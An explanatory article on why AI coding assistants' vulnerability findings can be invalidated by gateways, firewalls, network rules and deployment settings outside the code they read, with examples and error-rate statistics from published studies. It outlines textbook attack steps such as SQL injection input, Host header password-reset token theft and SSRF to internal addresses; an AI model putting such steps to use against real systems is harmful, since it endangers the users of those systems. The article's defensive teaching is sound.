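# Security findings by AI coding assistants that are invalidated by controls outside the code they can see

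## What can an AI coding assistant see when it reports a vulnerability?

AI coding assistants are programs that use a large language model to read, write and run code for a developer. Security teams also use them to look for vulnerabilities, and the assistants return a list of findings. A finding is a claim, by a tool or a person, that a piece of code contains a security problem. An assistant usually bases its findings on source code, but whether an attacker can do any harm also depends on the servers in front of the application, network rules, login services, and the deployment configuration (the settings that control how the code runs in production). An assistant can therefore describe a piece of code correctly but be wrong about whether the system is vulnerable.

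Suppose a web service contains this function:

```python
def get_invoices(request):
    user_id = request.headers["X-User-Id"]
    return database.invoices_for(user_id)
```

This invoice handler reads the user's identity from the X-User-Id header (a labelled line of text sent with a web request) and returns that user's invoices without checking anything else. Whoever sends a request chooses its headers, so an assistant that sees only this code has good reason to report that anyone can read any user's invoices.

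The report is right if clients can reach the handler directly, because an attacker can then change the X-User-Id header and download somebody else's invoices. But many companies place a gateway in front of their applications, a server that receives requests first and can reject, change or authenticate them. If the gateway removes the client's X-User-Id header, checks the user's login and writes a new header from the verified result, the forged value never reaches the handler and the report is wrong, even though the handler's code is identical in both systems.

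One real example is a component of Django, a widely used Python web framework, that logs in whichever user the web server names. Django's *How to authenticate using REMOTE_USER* warns developers never to deploy it where a client can supply the header that names the user, and to make sure the web server or reverse proxy (here, another name for a gateway) always sets or strips that header. Whether the warning applies also depends on which of two interfaces, WSGI or ASGI, the Python server uses to pass requests to the application. Under WSGI, the component's default configuration is safe from forged headers because only the server can set the value it reads, but under ASGI the warning applies in every configuration.

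According to Cratis, its gateway AuthProxy deletes four identity headers from every incoming request and gives the application only values taken from the authenticated session. Cratis adds that traffic must not be able to bypass the gateway. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes notes on security threats, also asks whether requests can bypass any proxy that adds a header to vouch for them. An assistant that sees only the function cannot settle the invoice finding, because the code does not show whether the gateway replaces the header or whether another route leads to the handler.

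### Weakness, exploitability and trust

A weakness is a flaw in the code, whether or not an attacker can use it. It is exploitable when an attacker can use it to cause harm in the production system. The weakness in the invoice handler is exploitable only without the gateway, but the flaw is in the code either way.

Official definitions separate weaknesses from vulnerabilities less clearly. MITRE's *About CWE*, the introduction to a public catalogue of weaknesses, defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers weaknesses in a whole information system, including its procedures and internal controls, that a threat source could exploit or trigger. But one of several definitions in NIST's *weakness* entry also requires that someone can exploit the bug,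 so two engineers can agree on every fact about the invoice handler and still disagree about whether it has a weakness or a vulnerability.

An outside control is a protection outside the code the assistant has read, such as a gateway rule, a network policy or a check in another service. It can move the trust boundary, the point where data passes from a party the system does not trust to one it does. If the gateway is in place, the boundary is at the gateway and the handler receives the header from a trusted party; otherwise, the boundary is at the handler's first line. A threat model is a written description of what a system protects, from whom, and which inputs and components it trusts.

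Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (May 2026), a guide that draws on the company's work with security teams, identifies poor understanding of trust boundaries as the most common cause of false positives. A model may assume that an attacker controls a configuration file that only administrators can edit. It may also mistake an internet-facing service for an internal one and miss real vulnerabilities. The guide gives no count of causes to support this ranking, so the ranking is best read as the experience of a company that sells such tools and has watched many teams use them.

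In *Through a Scanner Falsely*, Werrett (2025) describes a "critical" flaw flagged by an experimental AI reviewer at Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools. The code read the Host header, which names the site the client wants, and used it in a way that could affect where a login flow sent the user next. According to the reviewer's report, an attacker could redirect the flow, steal login codes and take over accounts, and the report included a command to demonstrate this. But Semgrep's infrastructure refuses requests with the wrong Host header, so the attack could not begin. Werrett grants that the weakness was in the code. He shows no configuration or test result that an outsider could check, and his employer sells customisable scanning rules as the remedy. Still, the case resembles the invoice handler, because the reviewer's reading of the code was plausible but did not account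 for what stood in front of it.

### How an assistant gathers its evidence

Static analysis examines code without running it. Traditional tools do this with rules and patterns that experts wrote in advance, such as a rule that flags unsafe paths from untrusted input to a sensitive operation (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*). An assistant that only reads code is also doing static analysis, though it reasons about the code instead of applying fixed rules.

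According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding assistant Claude Code searches the project for relevant files, opens some of them, and uses what it finds to decide where to look next. It can run any command that the developer could run from a terminal, including builds and tests, and it can see recent changes to the code. Initially, it can access only the directory where the developer started it and the subdirectories, and it needs permission for files elsewhere. Some simpler assistants see only the file open in the editor.

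Whatever the assistant reads must also fit into its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The window holds the conversation, file contents and command output. When it fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary that keeps the user's requests and key code snippets but may lose detailed instructions from early on. The assistant can also delegate work to subagents, which have their own windows and send back only a summary. So an assistant may have opened a file containing a check that rules out the vulnerability, but no longer have that check in its window when it writes its finding.

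A text search finds only what the searcher thinks to look for. Li and colleagues examined sessions in which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both missed a memory leak. Each assistant had inspected the right file and searched its text, but neither identified the project's own function for allocating the memory. The researchers think this was probably because the file was complex and more than 17,000 lines long. When they supplied a complete specification of the functions that allocate and release memory, Codex went from finding 34 of 50 known leaks to 45, and Claude Code went from 40 to 48. The gains suggest that missing information caused much of the problem. These errors were missed bugs rather than false positives, but an assistant that overlooks an allocation in a long file can also overlook a login check there, which could lead to a false positive.

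Running the program gives stronger evidence, but only about the copy the assistant runs. According to OpenAI's *FAQ* for Codex Security, its vulnerability-finding product, the system copies the repository into a temporary, isolated container and tries to reproduce likely vulnerabilities there. Such a test would probably succeed against the invoice handler, because the container holds the service but not the gateway. The assistant would start the service, send a forged header and receive the invoices. This would confirm the weakness but not show whether anyone can exploit it in production.

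Anthropic's guide explains that a test environment that ignores production defences produces findings about attacks that production already blocks, while one that leaves out a queue or a data store can hide real bugs. When a test fails to confirm a finding, OpenAI leaves the finding marked as unvalidated. Anthropic warns that failure to build a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the attack, does not make a finding false. OpenAI also says that Codex Security does not replace exploitability checks or human threat assessment.

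### Where the deciding fact may lie

The fact that determines whether a finding is valid may be in the same repository as the reported code, in another repository, or outside any repository. Each case needs a different remedy.

**Unread code in the same repository.** The invoice service might contain a separate file that verifies a signed login token and overwrites X-User-Id before any handler runs. The assistant has access to this file but may not have opened it, or may not have seen how it connects to the handler. It could correct the finding on its own by searching further.

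**Code and configuration in other repositories.** In many companies, a platform team keeps the gateway's rules in a separate repository. An assistant that starts in the invoice service's directory does not see those rules. OpenAI's *Codex Security* overview describes a product that scans the GitHub repositories a customer has connected and builds its context from the repository it is scanning. Someone could also give an assistant access to the gateway's repository, but the assistant or its user must first work out that the repository exists and is relevant to the finding.

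Some facts exist only in live settings or in people's knowledge, so an AI coding assistant cannot learn them by reading files. An engineer may have added a firewall rule by hand in a cloud provider's console, or changed the gateway during an outage and never updated the file that describes it. Other facts exist only as agreements between people, for example that the handler serves one internal billing program whose operators the company trusts. A security chief quoted in Anthropic's guide said that the model has "good context of the code, but not good context of us".

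Many organisations keep their configuration and infrastructure definitions in files, which an assistant can read as easily as any other code. If a company stores everything in one large repository, the gateway's rules move from the second zone into the first. The files cannot establish that production matches them, but commentators sometimes understate how much an assistant can see. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists system configuration, authentication processes, infrastructure dependencies and user behaviour as sources of security failure that source-code tools cannot observe.

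One team in Anthropic's guide ran a scan that flagged a vulnerability in a library. An engineer who read the transcript noticed that the agent had downloaded an older version than the one in production. The finding was true of the version the agent had downloaded. The team now builds its test containers with the same version of every dependency as production.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

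Triage means deciding whether a finding is real and how urgent it is. Reviewers who reject a finding during triage often label it a false positive, which can mean either that no weakness exists or that the weakness exists but nobody can exploit it in this deployment. In the first case, the assistant misread the code or overlooked a check in the same program that removes the flaw. The invoice handler behind a sound gateway is a false positive only in the sense that nobody can exploit it.

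Some organisations use "false positive" both for a flagged vulnerability that doesn't exist and for one that can't be exploited. Salesforce does this in *False Positives*, its instructions for developers who submit software for the company's security review. Others label the two separately. Checkmarx, which sells code-scanning tools, reserves "false positive" for a vulnerability that someone identified or associated wrongly. It gives a real vulnerability that does no harm the status "not affected", with a reason such as "protected at perimeter". The invoice handler behind its gateway would be a false positive at Salesforce and "not affected" at Checkmarx.

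CycloneDX's *Vulnerability Exploitability*, a guide to a standard format for recording whether a vulnerability affects a product, gives the example of a fictional company called Acme. Acme ships a billing program with a vulnerable version of the logging library Log4j. The public database gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Acme rates it low and records the program as "not affected" because checks on incoming data prevent the attack, but it still advises customers to upgrade. If Acme had written "false positive" instead, a later reader could have concluded that the program never contained the flawed library.

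A published error rate depends on which meaning of "false positive" is used. The usual measure is the false discovery rate, the share of reported findings that are false positives. If a tool reports N findings, of which W point to no weakness and C point to a real weakness that an outside control blocks, the rate is W/N under the narrow meaning and (W + C)/N under the broad one. The table gives invented figures for two tools with 100 findings each.

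| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| No weakness exists | 30 | 45 |
| Weakness exists, but an outside control blocks it | 40 | 5 |
| Exploitable | 30 | 50 |
| False discovery rate, "no weakness" | 30% | 45% |
| False discovery rate, "not exploitable" | 70% | 50% |

B is much better on the broad meaning, but A looks better if A's maker publishes 30% and B's maker publishes 50%. The broad rate also depends on the company's outside controls as well as the tool. If the company removes those controls, A's broad rate falls from 70% to 30%, although neither the tool nor the code has changed.

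The definition of a false positive can change even within one study. On a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, Li and colleagues counted a warning as a false positive if it involved a file known to be vulnerable but did not match the known flaw. They acknowledge that some of these warnings could in theory be previously unknown vulnerabilities. On current open-source projects, they had Codex judge whether each sampled warning was a true vulnerability, and people checked a subset of its answers. Neither procedure accounts for the controls protecting a particular installation. For open-source code, it hardly could, because companies run the same program with different protections, such as behind a strict gateway or directly on the open internet.

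Anthropic's guide describes one team whose 40% false positive rate doesn't quite fit either meaning. The team was scanning a large project, and when it investigated the rate, it found that the findings were reproducible and the proofs of concept worked. The developers who owned the code had dismissed the findings because the bugs fell outside the project's threat model. A researcher who scored them by whether the attack ran would have counted them as correct.

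## Which controls outside the code can stop an attack, and how?

To attack a web application, an attacker must reach the vulnerable code, send it a harmful value, get that value to a sensitive operation unchanged, and gain something from the result. A control outside the code blocks or weakens one of these steps. The gateway in front of the invoice handler blocks the second step, because it discards the header value the attacker chose.

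Some controls prevent the attack for everyone, as this gateway does if all traffic passes through it. Others limit who can attempt it. If a function with a flawed database query requires a login, strangers can't reach it, but any customer with an account can still exploit the flaw. Other controls limit the damage. For example, if the function's database account can read only two tables, an attacker can't use the flaw to read the rest. Only a control that prevents the attack invalidates the finding. If a control narrows access or limits damage, the finding is still valid, but its severity should be lower.

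Whether a control fully refutes a finding depends on what the finding claims. If a finding says that "anyone on the internet can delete every invoice" through a flawed query, a login requirement refutes "anyone" and a read-only database account refutes "delete". The query is still exploitable, though, so a reviewer should rewrite the finding and keep it open. The same login requirement would fully refute a finding that claimed only "this page needs no login". Django's overview of its security features reminds people assessing individual points in an audit that one apparent weakness does not necessarily compromise a whole site, and that securing one route of attack does not make a site secure.

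### Input checks that run before the code

Suppose the invoice service also has a function that looks up one invoice by number:

```python
def show_invoice(request, invoice_id):
    return database.run(f"SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = {invoice_id}")
```

SQL is the language most programs use to query databases. MITRE's *CWE-89* describes SQL injection as building an SQL command from outside input without neutralising the parts that could change the command's meaning, and this function does that. If `invoice_id` is the text `7 OR TRUE`, the database returns every invoice.

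But the application has a routing file, which maps web addresses to functions, and it might contain the line `path("invoices/<int:invoice_id>/", show_invoice)`. Because of the word `int`, Django matches the address only if that part consists of digits, and it converts the digits to a number before calling the function. A request containing `7 OR TRUE` matches no route and gets a "not found" error. According to OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a web security non-profit, input is safe to add to a query once the program has converted it to something other than text, such as a number, a date or a true-or-false value. The route therefore prevents injection through that address. It doesn't protect the function if another route passes it text, or if a nightly job calls it with values from a file.

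The typed route also doesn't stop a customer from changing the 7 in the address to an 8. Both are valid numbers, and the function never checks whose invoice it returns. OWASP points out that attackers can replace one legal value with another that they have no right to use. An assistant that reported both an injection flaw and a missing ownership check in `show_invoice` could be wrong about the injection flaw but right about the missing check.

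Gateways can make similar checks with a schema, a description of the type and form that each field of a request must have. How much this helps depends on what the schema permits. It can keep SQL commands out of a field by accepting only whole numbers, or only the words "date" and "amount" as a sort order. But a surname field has to accept the apostrophe in O'Brien, which also ends a piece of text in SQL, so commands could still get through. OWASP cautions that validated data may still be unsafe to join into an SQL query. GitHub (2022) recommends narrowing the input an attacker can supply, but not as the primary defence against injection. It also gives a query for CodeQL, its code-analysis tool, that lists potentially untrusted parameters without a validation annotation in applications built on Spring, a Java framework. Because that query searches only the application's code, it would still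 list a parameter that a gateway had already checked.

Deriv AI's *Why half your AI SAST findings are wrong*, a practitioner's article on AI tools that scan source code, describes a scanner that reports SQL injection in a function behind a gateway that strips special characters. The gateway can invalidate the finding if the query puts the input between quotation marks, because the attacker usually needs a quotation mark to break out and the gateway removes it. In `show_invoice`, the query has no quotation marks around the number, so an attacker could send `7 OR TRUE`, which the gateway would let through because it contains only letters, spaces and a digit.

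Generic filters are even weaker against cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker places a script in a page and another user's browser runs it. The encoding that makes a value harmless depends on where the application prints it, and encoding that works between two HTML tags does not work inside a block of JavaScript. For this reason, OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* lists relying on filters that process every request as a common mistake. It adds that these filters often skip cookies and other headers that the page may also print. It says they can work in very specific applications, such as those where every displayed input must consist of letters and digits.

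### Gateways, web servers and the Host header

A gateway can do more than replace identity headers, but much depends on its exact configuration. One example is how it handles the Host header, which names the site the client wants. *HTTP Host header attacks*, training material from the security-testing company PortSwigger, explains that off-the-shelf applications often have no record of their own domain, so they take it from the Host header when they write a full web address, such as a link in an email.

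Password resets are vulnerable if the application builds the reset link from the request's Host header. The attacker requests a reset for the victim's account and changes the Host header to `attacker.example`. The application then emails the victim a link to `attacker.example` that contains the secret reset token. If the victim clicks it, the attacker receives the token and can set a new password. GitHub's *Host header poisoning in email generation* documents a CodeQL rule for this pattern and assigns it a severity of 9.8. That score is fixed for the rule, so it stays the same even if a server in front of the application refuses forged Host headers.

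If such a server refuses them, the attacker's first request never reaches the application and the finding is invalid. But having a server in front is not enough. nginx, a web server that many companies use as a gateway, chooses which site receives a request by comparing the Host header with the names of its configured sites. According to nginx, a request that matches no name goes to the default site, which is the first one in the configuration unless the administrator chooses another. If the invoice service is the only configured site, it receives every request, whatever the Host header. *Requests and static files*, a tutorial on nginx, shows a configuration that refuses requests that match no name, with a default site that closes the connection and a separate entry for the one real hostname.

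Django still recommends configuring the web server to validate the Host header, but it now warns that in many common servers a configuration that seems to do this may not. The Apache web server, for instance, can pass on a forged Host header even when the administrator has given the Django site its own named entry. Django therefore has its own list of permitted hosts, the `ALLOWED_HOSTS` setting. LearnDjango's *Django Best Practices* explains that, with debug mode off, an empty list makes Django reject every request with an error. The check runs only when code calls Django's `get_host()` method, so a function that reads the raw header skips it. An assistant that finds a populated `ALLOWED_HOSTS` still has to check how the reported function gets the host.

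### The Semgrep case

The Semgrep finding that Werrett described in November 2025 involved the same header but a different attack. The account takeover in the AI reviewer's report depended on OAuth, a protocol that lets people log in to a website with an account held elsewhere. In a typical OAuth login, the website sends the user's browser to a login provider, along with a return address. The provider checks the user's identity and sends the browser to that address with a short-lived code, which the website exchanges for access to the account.

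In Semgrep's code, the hostname from the request could influence that return address. The reviewer inferred that an attacker could put another domain in the Host header and have the provider send the code there. Its demonstration used curl, which sends web requests from a terminal.

Semgrep's infrastructure blocks the first step of this attack by refusing requests with the wrong Host header. Werrett also mentions load balancers, reverse proxies, browser constraints and the way OAuth works, but doesn't explain how each applied.

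The browser constraint is probably that browsers set the Host header from the address the user is visiting and do not let a web page change it. An attacker can use curl to forge the header on their own request, but stealing an account requires a forged header on the victim's login request. To get around this, the attacker would need something else, such as a shared cache that stores the response to the forged request and serves it to other people. OAuth login providers commonly refuse return addresses that the website did not register in advance.

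If the infrastructure's refusal works as Werrett describes, it is enough to invalidate the finding. The browser constraint would not invalidate every Host header finding. In the password reset attack, the attacker sends the forged request and the application emails the victim, so the victim's browser never has to send a false header.

Werrett still recommends that the code validate the header, though he does not think every such weakness is an emergency when other layers protect the system. He worried that a software engineer might receive this alarming report without the security experience to doubt it. So he asked the model for facts about the code and suggestions about what other context to check, and did not send its output to the engineers.

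### Identity headers, refused routes and malformed responses

Some cloud platforms provide the header replacement that the invoice handler needs. Microsoft's *Work with user identities in Azure App Service authentication* explains that the platform puts the verified user's details into request headers such as `X-MS-CLIENT-PRINCIPAL-ID` and does not allow external requests to set them. A function that trusts this header would look much like the invoice handler to an assistant, but a forged header from outside would not reach it. The guarantee covers the platform's own headers, and nothing in Microsoft's description suggests that the platform would remove a header the developer invented, such as `X-User-Id`.

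Gateways can also block whole routes. A company might block every address that begins with `/admin` at its public gateway while employees use those pages over the internal network. This refutes a finding that anyone on the internet can open the admin pages. If the finding is that the pages lack an access check, the block only reduces the exposure, because every employee and anyone who takes over an employee's computer can still open them.

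A web server that follows the HTTP specification can also block an attack by not sending invalid characters to the client. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* describes reports about a web framework that lets developers add headers to responses. The supposed attack requires a developer to put untrusted input straight into a header and the server to violate the specification by sending the invalid characters. The report's author had assumed that this standard protection was missing, whereas Semgrep's reviewer had apparently not considered one.

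### Web application firewalls

A web application firewall (WAF) blocks requests that match patterns typical of known attacks. It could stop a crude SQL injection attempt from reaching the application. However, the flaw remains, and an attacker can keep rewriting the request until it matches no pattern. OWASP calls WAFs unreliable, says that new ways around them appear regularly, and does not recommend them for preventing cross-site scripting. A WAF therefore limits the likely attackers to those who can find a request it misses.

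Some attacks contain nothing for a WAF's patterns to match. A forged `X-User-Id: 1042` header looks exactly like a genuine one, and a request for somebody else's invoice looks like any other invoice request. Other attacks never reach the WAF. For example, a page's JavaScript may write the part of the address after the `#` sign into the page. Browsers do not send that part to the server, so a malicious script in it can run without passing through the WAF. OWASP notes that WAFs miss attacks that happen entirely in the browser.

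NCC Group's *The disadvantages of a blacklist based approach to input validation* (2018) examines why it is hard to make any list of forbidden inputs fully effective. But many WAFs also let administrators write rules for what a request must look like. A rule that the invoice number must contain only digits can prevent injection in the same way as Django's typed route. An assistant that learns only that "a WAF is in place" cannot tell which kind of rule covers the reported function.

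### Network rules

Network segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts the connections between them. A company might put the invoice service in a private subnet, a range of addresses that computers on the internet cannot connect to directly. In Kubernetes, a system for running applications in containers, a network policy can specify which groups of containers may connect to the service and on which ports.

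Network rules stop the attacker from connecting to the code. They work on addresses and ports, so an ordinary network policy cannot distinguish a forged header from a real one when both arrive from an allowed source. A policy that admits only the gateway would not protect the invoice handler on its own, because the gateway might pass the client's header along unchanged. A gateway that replaces the header would not be enough either if another container could connect to the handler directly. Using both controls prevents the attack. An assistant could wrongly report that the handler is exploitable if it checks each control separately, or that it is safe if it finds only the gateway.

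For most other findings, segmentation limits who can connect. Django's documentation suggests using a firewall to limit access to the database and caching system. If an assistant reports that the cache has no password, such a firewall blocks connections from all but the permitted servers, but an attacker who controls any of those servers can still read the cache.

Inbound rules do little against server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes the server send a request on the attacker's behalf. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* gives the example of a website that downloads an image from any address the user supplies. An attacker supplies the address of a page on the company's internal network, and the server, which has access to that network, fetches it. The inbound request is an ordinary request to a public page. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Server Side Request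 Forgery* explains that the attack is so useful to attackers because the server making the request is probably already behind the firewall.

Blocking outbound traffic is more useful here. PHP Dictionary's *Egress Filtering* defines the practice as allowing a server to connect only to known destinations, ports and protocols, and blocking or logging everything else. OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021) recommends firewall rules that deny all but essential traffic inside the company's network. An assistant's finding that an attacker can use the image downloader to reach the payroll server is invalid if the outbound rules block every connection from the downloader to that server.

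The general finding, that the attacker can choose where the server sends requests, usually remains valid because the downloader must still be able to connect to some destinations to do its job. OWASP lists other targets, including services that listen only on the same machine and files on the server, which an attacker may be able to read with an address that begins with `file://`. Requests for these may never cross the firewall. OWASP (2024) adds that local services often run without a login, and that an attacker may be able to reach neighbouring servers without passing the firewall at the edge of the network. Many cloud platforms also have a metadata service, at an address such as `169.254.169.254`, that can hold sensitive information about the server. Whether a particular outbound rule covers that address needs a separate check.

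### Login layers and mutual TLS

An identity-aware proxy is a gateway that checks who the user is before it passes a request to the application. It can invalidate a finding that a page is open to anonymous users, but only if it is set to require a login. Azure Container Apps, a Microsoft service for running applications, has two settings for this. According to Microsoft, "Require authentication" rejects requests from people who have not logged in, while "Allow unauthenticated access" passes those requests to the application, whose code must then allow or refuse them. Under the second setting, an assistant that reports a missing login check may be right even though the login service is running.

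Requiring a login seldom invalidates a finding about what a logged-in user may do. Deriv AI describes a scanner that finds an account number passed onward without an ownership check and rates the finding critical. A gateway outside that code may add a verified identity, or a later service may check the account against that identity. Verifying the user's identity is not enough by itself, because some program still has to compare that user with the account's owner. If no program does, any customer can read any other customer's account.

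Google's proxy can send the application a signed statement of the user's identity alongside ordinary identity headers. The application verifies the signature with Google's public key, and an attacker cannot forge it because only Google holds the matching private key. Google Cloud's *Securing your app with signed headers* recommends this check in case someone accidentally disables the proxy, misconfigures a firewall or gains access from inside the same cloud project. Google Cloud's *使用签名标头保护应用的安全*, the Chinese edition of the page, explains that the proxy deletes any headers beginning with `x-goog-` that a client supplies, but that an attacker who bypasses the proxy can forge the unsigned ones. An assistant can therefore check which header the code uses, because a function that verifies the signed header depends much less on the network around it than one that trusts the plain header.

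Services can authenticate each other with mutual TLS. In an ordinary encrypted web connection, only the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. With mutual TLS, the client presents one too, and the server refuses clients whose certificates it does not trust. The certificate identifies the program, not the person using it, so a trusted billing program could still send the invoice handler the wrong user's identity. The connection must also use TLS. In a reply to Pernica's (2023) question, *Azure AD B2C API Connector doesn't send X-ARR-ClientCert header*, a Microsoft employee explained that an Azure site receives no client certificate over plain HTTP, so an application that needs certificates should not allow HTTP requests.

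### Deployment settings

Whether some findings are valid depends on a single setting. Many web frameworks have a debug mode that shows developers detailed error information, including parts of the source code. If an assistant reports that error pages reveal this information, but production runs with debug mode off, the setting prevents the attack. The repository may contain only a default value that the production environment overrides.

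The safety of file uploads also depends on the web server's settings. An attacker might upload a program written in PHP, a common web programming language, and then request the file's address in the hope that the server will run it. Django's documentation advises administrators who serve their own files to disable components such as Apache's `mod_php`, which would run the file as code. With every such component disabled, the server sends the file back as data and the attack fails. The same upload page may still be open to another attack, because according to the documentation, an HTML file that starts with a valid PNG header can pass Django's image check. Under some server configurations, a browser will then treat the file as a web page and run any scripts in it.

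The web server can also impose limits that the application lacks. An assistant may report that an attacker could fill the disk because an upload form accepts files of any size. Django recommends setting a size limit in the web server, because its own `DATA_UPLOAD_MAX_MEMORY_SIZE` setting does not cover form submissions that contain files, and under ASGI it may write the whole request to disk before checking any file's size. The web server's limit stops a single enormous upload but not thousands of smaller ones. Django also does not limit login attempts, and suggests using a plugin or a web server module to do so. A finding that the login page permits unlimited password guesses may therefore be true of the application but not of the deployed system, though a limit only slows guessing, and an attacker could still guess correctly.

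Permissions usually limit the damage an attack can do. OWASP advises companies to give each application's database account only the access it needs. Its example is a login page, which has to read usernames and passwords but never write them, and a sign-up page, which has to add new ones. If each page uses a separate database account with only those permissions, an attacker who exploits an injection flaw on the login page could read the table of usernames and passwords but not alter it. A company can also restrict the login page's account to a view, a limited version of the table that might show hashed passwords (scrambled values that are hard to reverse) instead of the originals.

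Permissions can also make a finding worse than the code suggests. On Microsoft's SQL Server, an application needs an extra permission to run stored procedures, which are queries saved in the database. OWASP describes companies whose central user management offered only three standard roles, and only the database owner role included this permission. Web applications therefore had to run as owners, so an attacker who broke into the server gained full rights to the database, when they might otherwise have been able only to read it. An assistant that assumes typical permissions could underrate the flaw.

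Deserialization rebuilds program objects from stored or transmitted bytes, and unsafe deserialization can let an attacker run commands. OWASP's *Validate All Inputs* recommends running code that deserializes data in temporary containers with very few privileges and restricted network connections. An attacker's commands can do less inside such a container, but they still run, so a report of code execution would be correct.

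### Limits that the browser enforces

Browsers enforce some protections for a website, usually when its responses contain headers that turn them on. A web server or gateway can add these headers, so an assistant that searches only the application's code may wrongly report them as missing. A common finding of this type is about clickjacking, in which a malicious site displays another site in a frame and tricks the user into clicking on it. The `X-Frame-Options` header can stop the browser from displaying a page in a frame. If the gateway adds it to every page, the finding is invalid for browsers that support it.

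A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a header that lists the sources from which a page may load scripts and other content. It can also block scripts written directly into the page, a method many XSS attacks use. Suppose an assistant correctly finds that an invoice's description appears on the page without encoding. An attacker can still insert a script, but a strict policy stops the browser from running it. OWASP recommends CSP as an additional layer because mistakes in the policy are easy to make. Django also advises against exempting individual pages, since an attacker may be able to use a flaw on an unprotected page to attack protected pages on the same site. Unless someone has tested the actual policy against the reported flaw, CSP justifies lowering the finding's severity but not dismissing it.

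Trusted Types, a related feature, makes the browser reject plain text in operations that could run it as code, so developers must first pass the text through an approved function. OWASP, which describes the feature for browsers based on Chromium, considers it one of the few controls that eliminate whole classes of XSS in page scripts. It does not protect people whose browsers do not support it, and a carelessly written approved function would let harmful text through.

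OWASP treats cookie settings as a way to limit the impact of XSS rather than prevent it. Scripts cannot read a cookie marked `HttpOnly`, so if the user's session cookie has this setting, an attacker's script cannot copy it and send it elsewhere. The script can still send requests from the victim's browser, which attaches the cookie automatically.

Uploaded files are safer on a separate domain, because browsers prevent scripts on one site from reading most data on another. Django recommends an address such as `usercontent-example.com` for a site at `example.com`, and says a subdomain such as `usercontent.example.com` is not sufficient. A malicious script in an uploaded file may still run on the separate domain, but it cannot read the main site's pages. MDN's *Input validation* also advises developers to store uploads on a different host if possible.

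These headers don't protect against an attacker who sends requests with curl, which ignores them. A browser rule that stops other websites from reading invoices would not stop someone who forges an `X-User-Id` header directly.

### Findings, controls and what remains

This table shows what each control does when it works and covers every route to the code. "Prevents" applies only to the finding in the same row.

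| Finding | Outside control | Effect | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection through an invoice number | Route or schema that accepts only whole numbers | Prevents | Requests for other people's invoices |
| SQL injection through a text field | WAF that blocks known attack patterns | Narrows | Requests that match no pattern |
| SQL injection that reads and changes data | Read-only database account | Limits | All data that the account can read |
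| Forged identity header | Gateway that replaces the header, plus a network rule that admits only the gateway | Prevents | Actions that the real user should not be allowed to take |
| Forged Host header in a password reset | Gateway that refuses unknown hosts | Prevents | Other headers that may override the host, such as `X-Forwarded-Host` |
| Page open to anonymous users | Proxy that requires a login | Prevents | Misuse by anyone with an account |
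| Internal service that accepts any caller | Mutual TLS | Narrows | Misuse by, or through, a trusted program |
| SSRF to any destination | Outbound traffic blocked by default | Limits | Permitted destinations, local files and services on the same machine |
| Server runs an uploaded program | Script execution disabled | Prevents | Uploaded web pages that run scripts in a browser |
| Error pages reveal source code | Debug mode off | Prevents | Details that the application writes into its own error messages |
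| Clickjacking | `X-Frame-Options` added by the gateway | Prevents | Browsers that do not support the header |
| XSS | Content Security Policy | Narrows | Scripts that the policy permits, and pages it does not cover |
| XSS that steals a session cookie | `HttpOnly` cookie | Limits | Actions that the script takes in the victim's browser |

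## How often are AI findings wrong because the assistant missed code in the same repository?

An assistant sometimes reports a vulnerability because it never opened, or did not understand, a file in the same repository that makes the code safe. The most direct evidence is a project-scale study by Li and colleagues, who ran Codex, Claude Code and nine other tools on 24 open-source projects or modules. Codex was wrong in 9 of its 44 warnings and Claude Code in 103 of its 131. Li and colleagues attributed 20 of Claude Code's errors, and none of Codex's, to a failure to follow the program across functions and files. They attributed another 19 of Claude Code's errors, and 3 of Codex's, to an overlooked check or similar safeguard. Missing or misread code therefore accounts for about a fifth of Claude Code's errors, or nearly two fifths if the overlooked safeguards are included.

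### Error rates on current projects

Li and colleagues chose nine C and C++ projects or modules, five of them parts of the Linux kernel, and 15 Java projects. They searched each one for a single type of weakness that had affected it in the past, such as memory leaks or cross-site scripting. They ran Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both without internet search. In their results, a "false positive" is a report of a weakness that the code does not contain.

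| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| C and C++: false positives / warnings | 2 / 22 (9%) | 40 / 54 (74%) |
| Java: false positives / warnings | 7 / 22 (32%) | 63 / 77 (82%) |
| Total: false positives / warnings | 9 / 44 (20%) | 103 / 131 (79%) |

Claude Code did worst on command injection and code injection, where all 25 of its warnings were wrong. Its overall rate of wrong warnings was close to that of CodeQL, a rule-based tool whose sampled warnings were wrong 86% of the time on the C and C++ projects and 77% of the time on the Java ones. The two assistants differed in both tool and model, so comparing them does not show which one made the difference.

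Codex had a low rate, but it also missed more known Java vulnerabilities than Claude Code. On a separate set of 155, Codex found 99 and Claude Code found 127. On 110 known C and C++ vulnerabilities, Codex found 66 and Claude Code found 65.

The researchers think that Claude Code was wrong more often because it reports suspicious code before fully checking how data reaches that code. They point out that Codex made about 32 tool calls (file searches, commands and similar actions) for each warning, while Claude Code made about 21. This is weak evidence because Claude Code made almost twice as many calls in total (2,702 against 1,415). Its ratio is lower only because it reported three times as many warnings.

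None of the eight weakness types in the study was a missing login or ownership check, so the results don't show how often an assistant would wrongly report the invoice handler as vulnerable when another file in the repository checks the user's identity.

### The causes of the errors

Li and colleagues assigned each false positive one primary cause. The table shows the counts for the two assistants and CodeQL, with the rarer causes combined.

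| Primary cause | Codex | Claude Code | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated harmless code as relevant to a vulnerability | 3 | 43 | 114 |
| Did not follow data across functions, files or modules | 0 | 20 | 252 |
| Followed a path that the program cannot take | 2 | 15 | 110 |
| Overlooked a guard, sanitizer, initialization or release | 3 | 19 | 66 |
| Other | 1 | 6 | 162 |
| Total | 9 | 103 | 704 |

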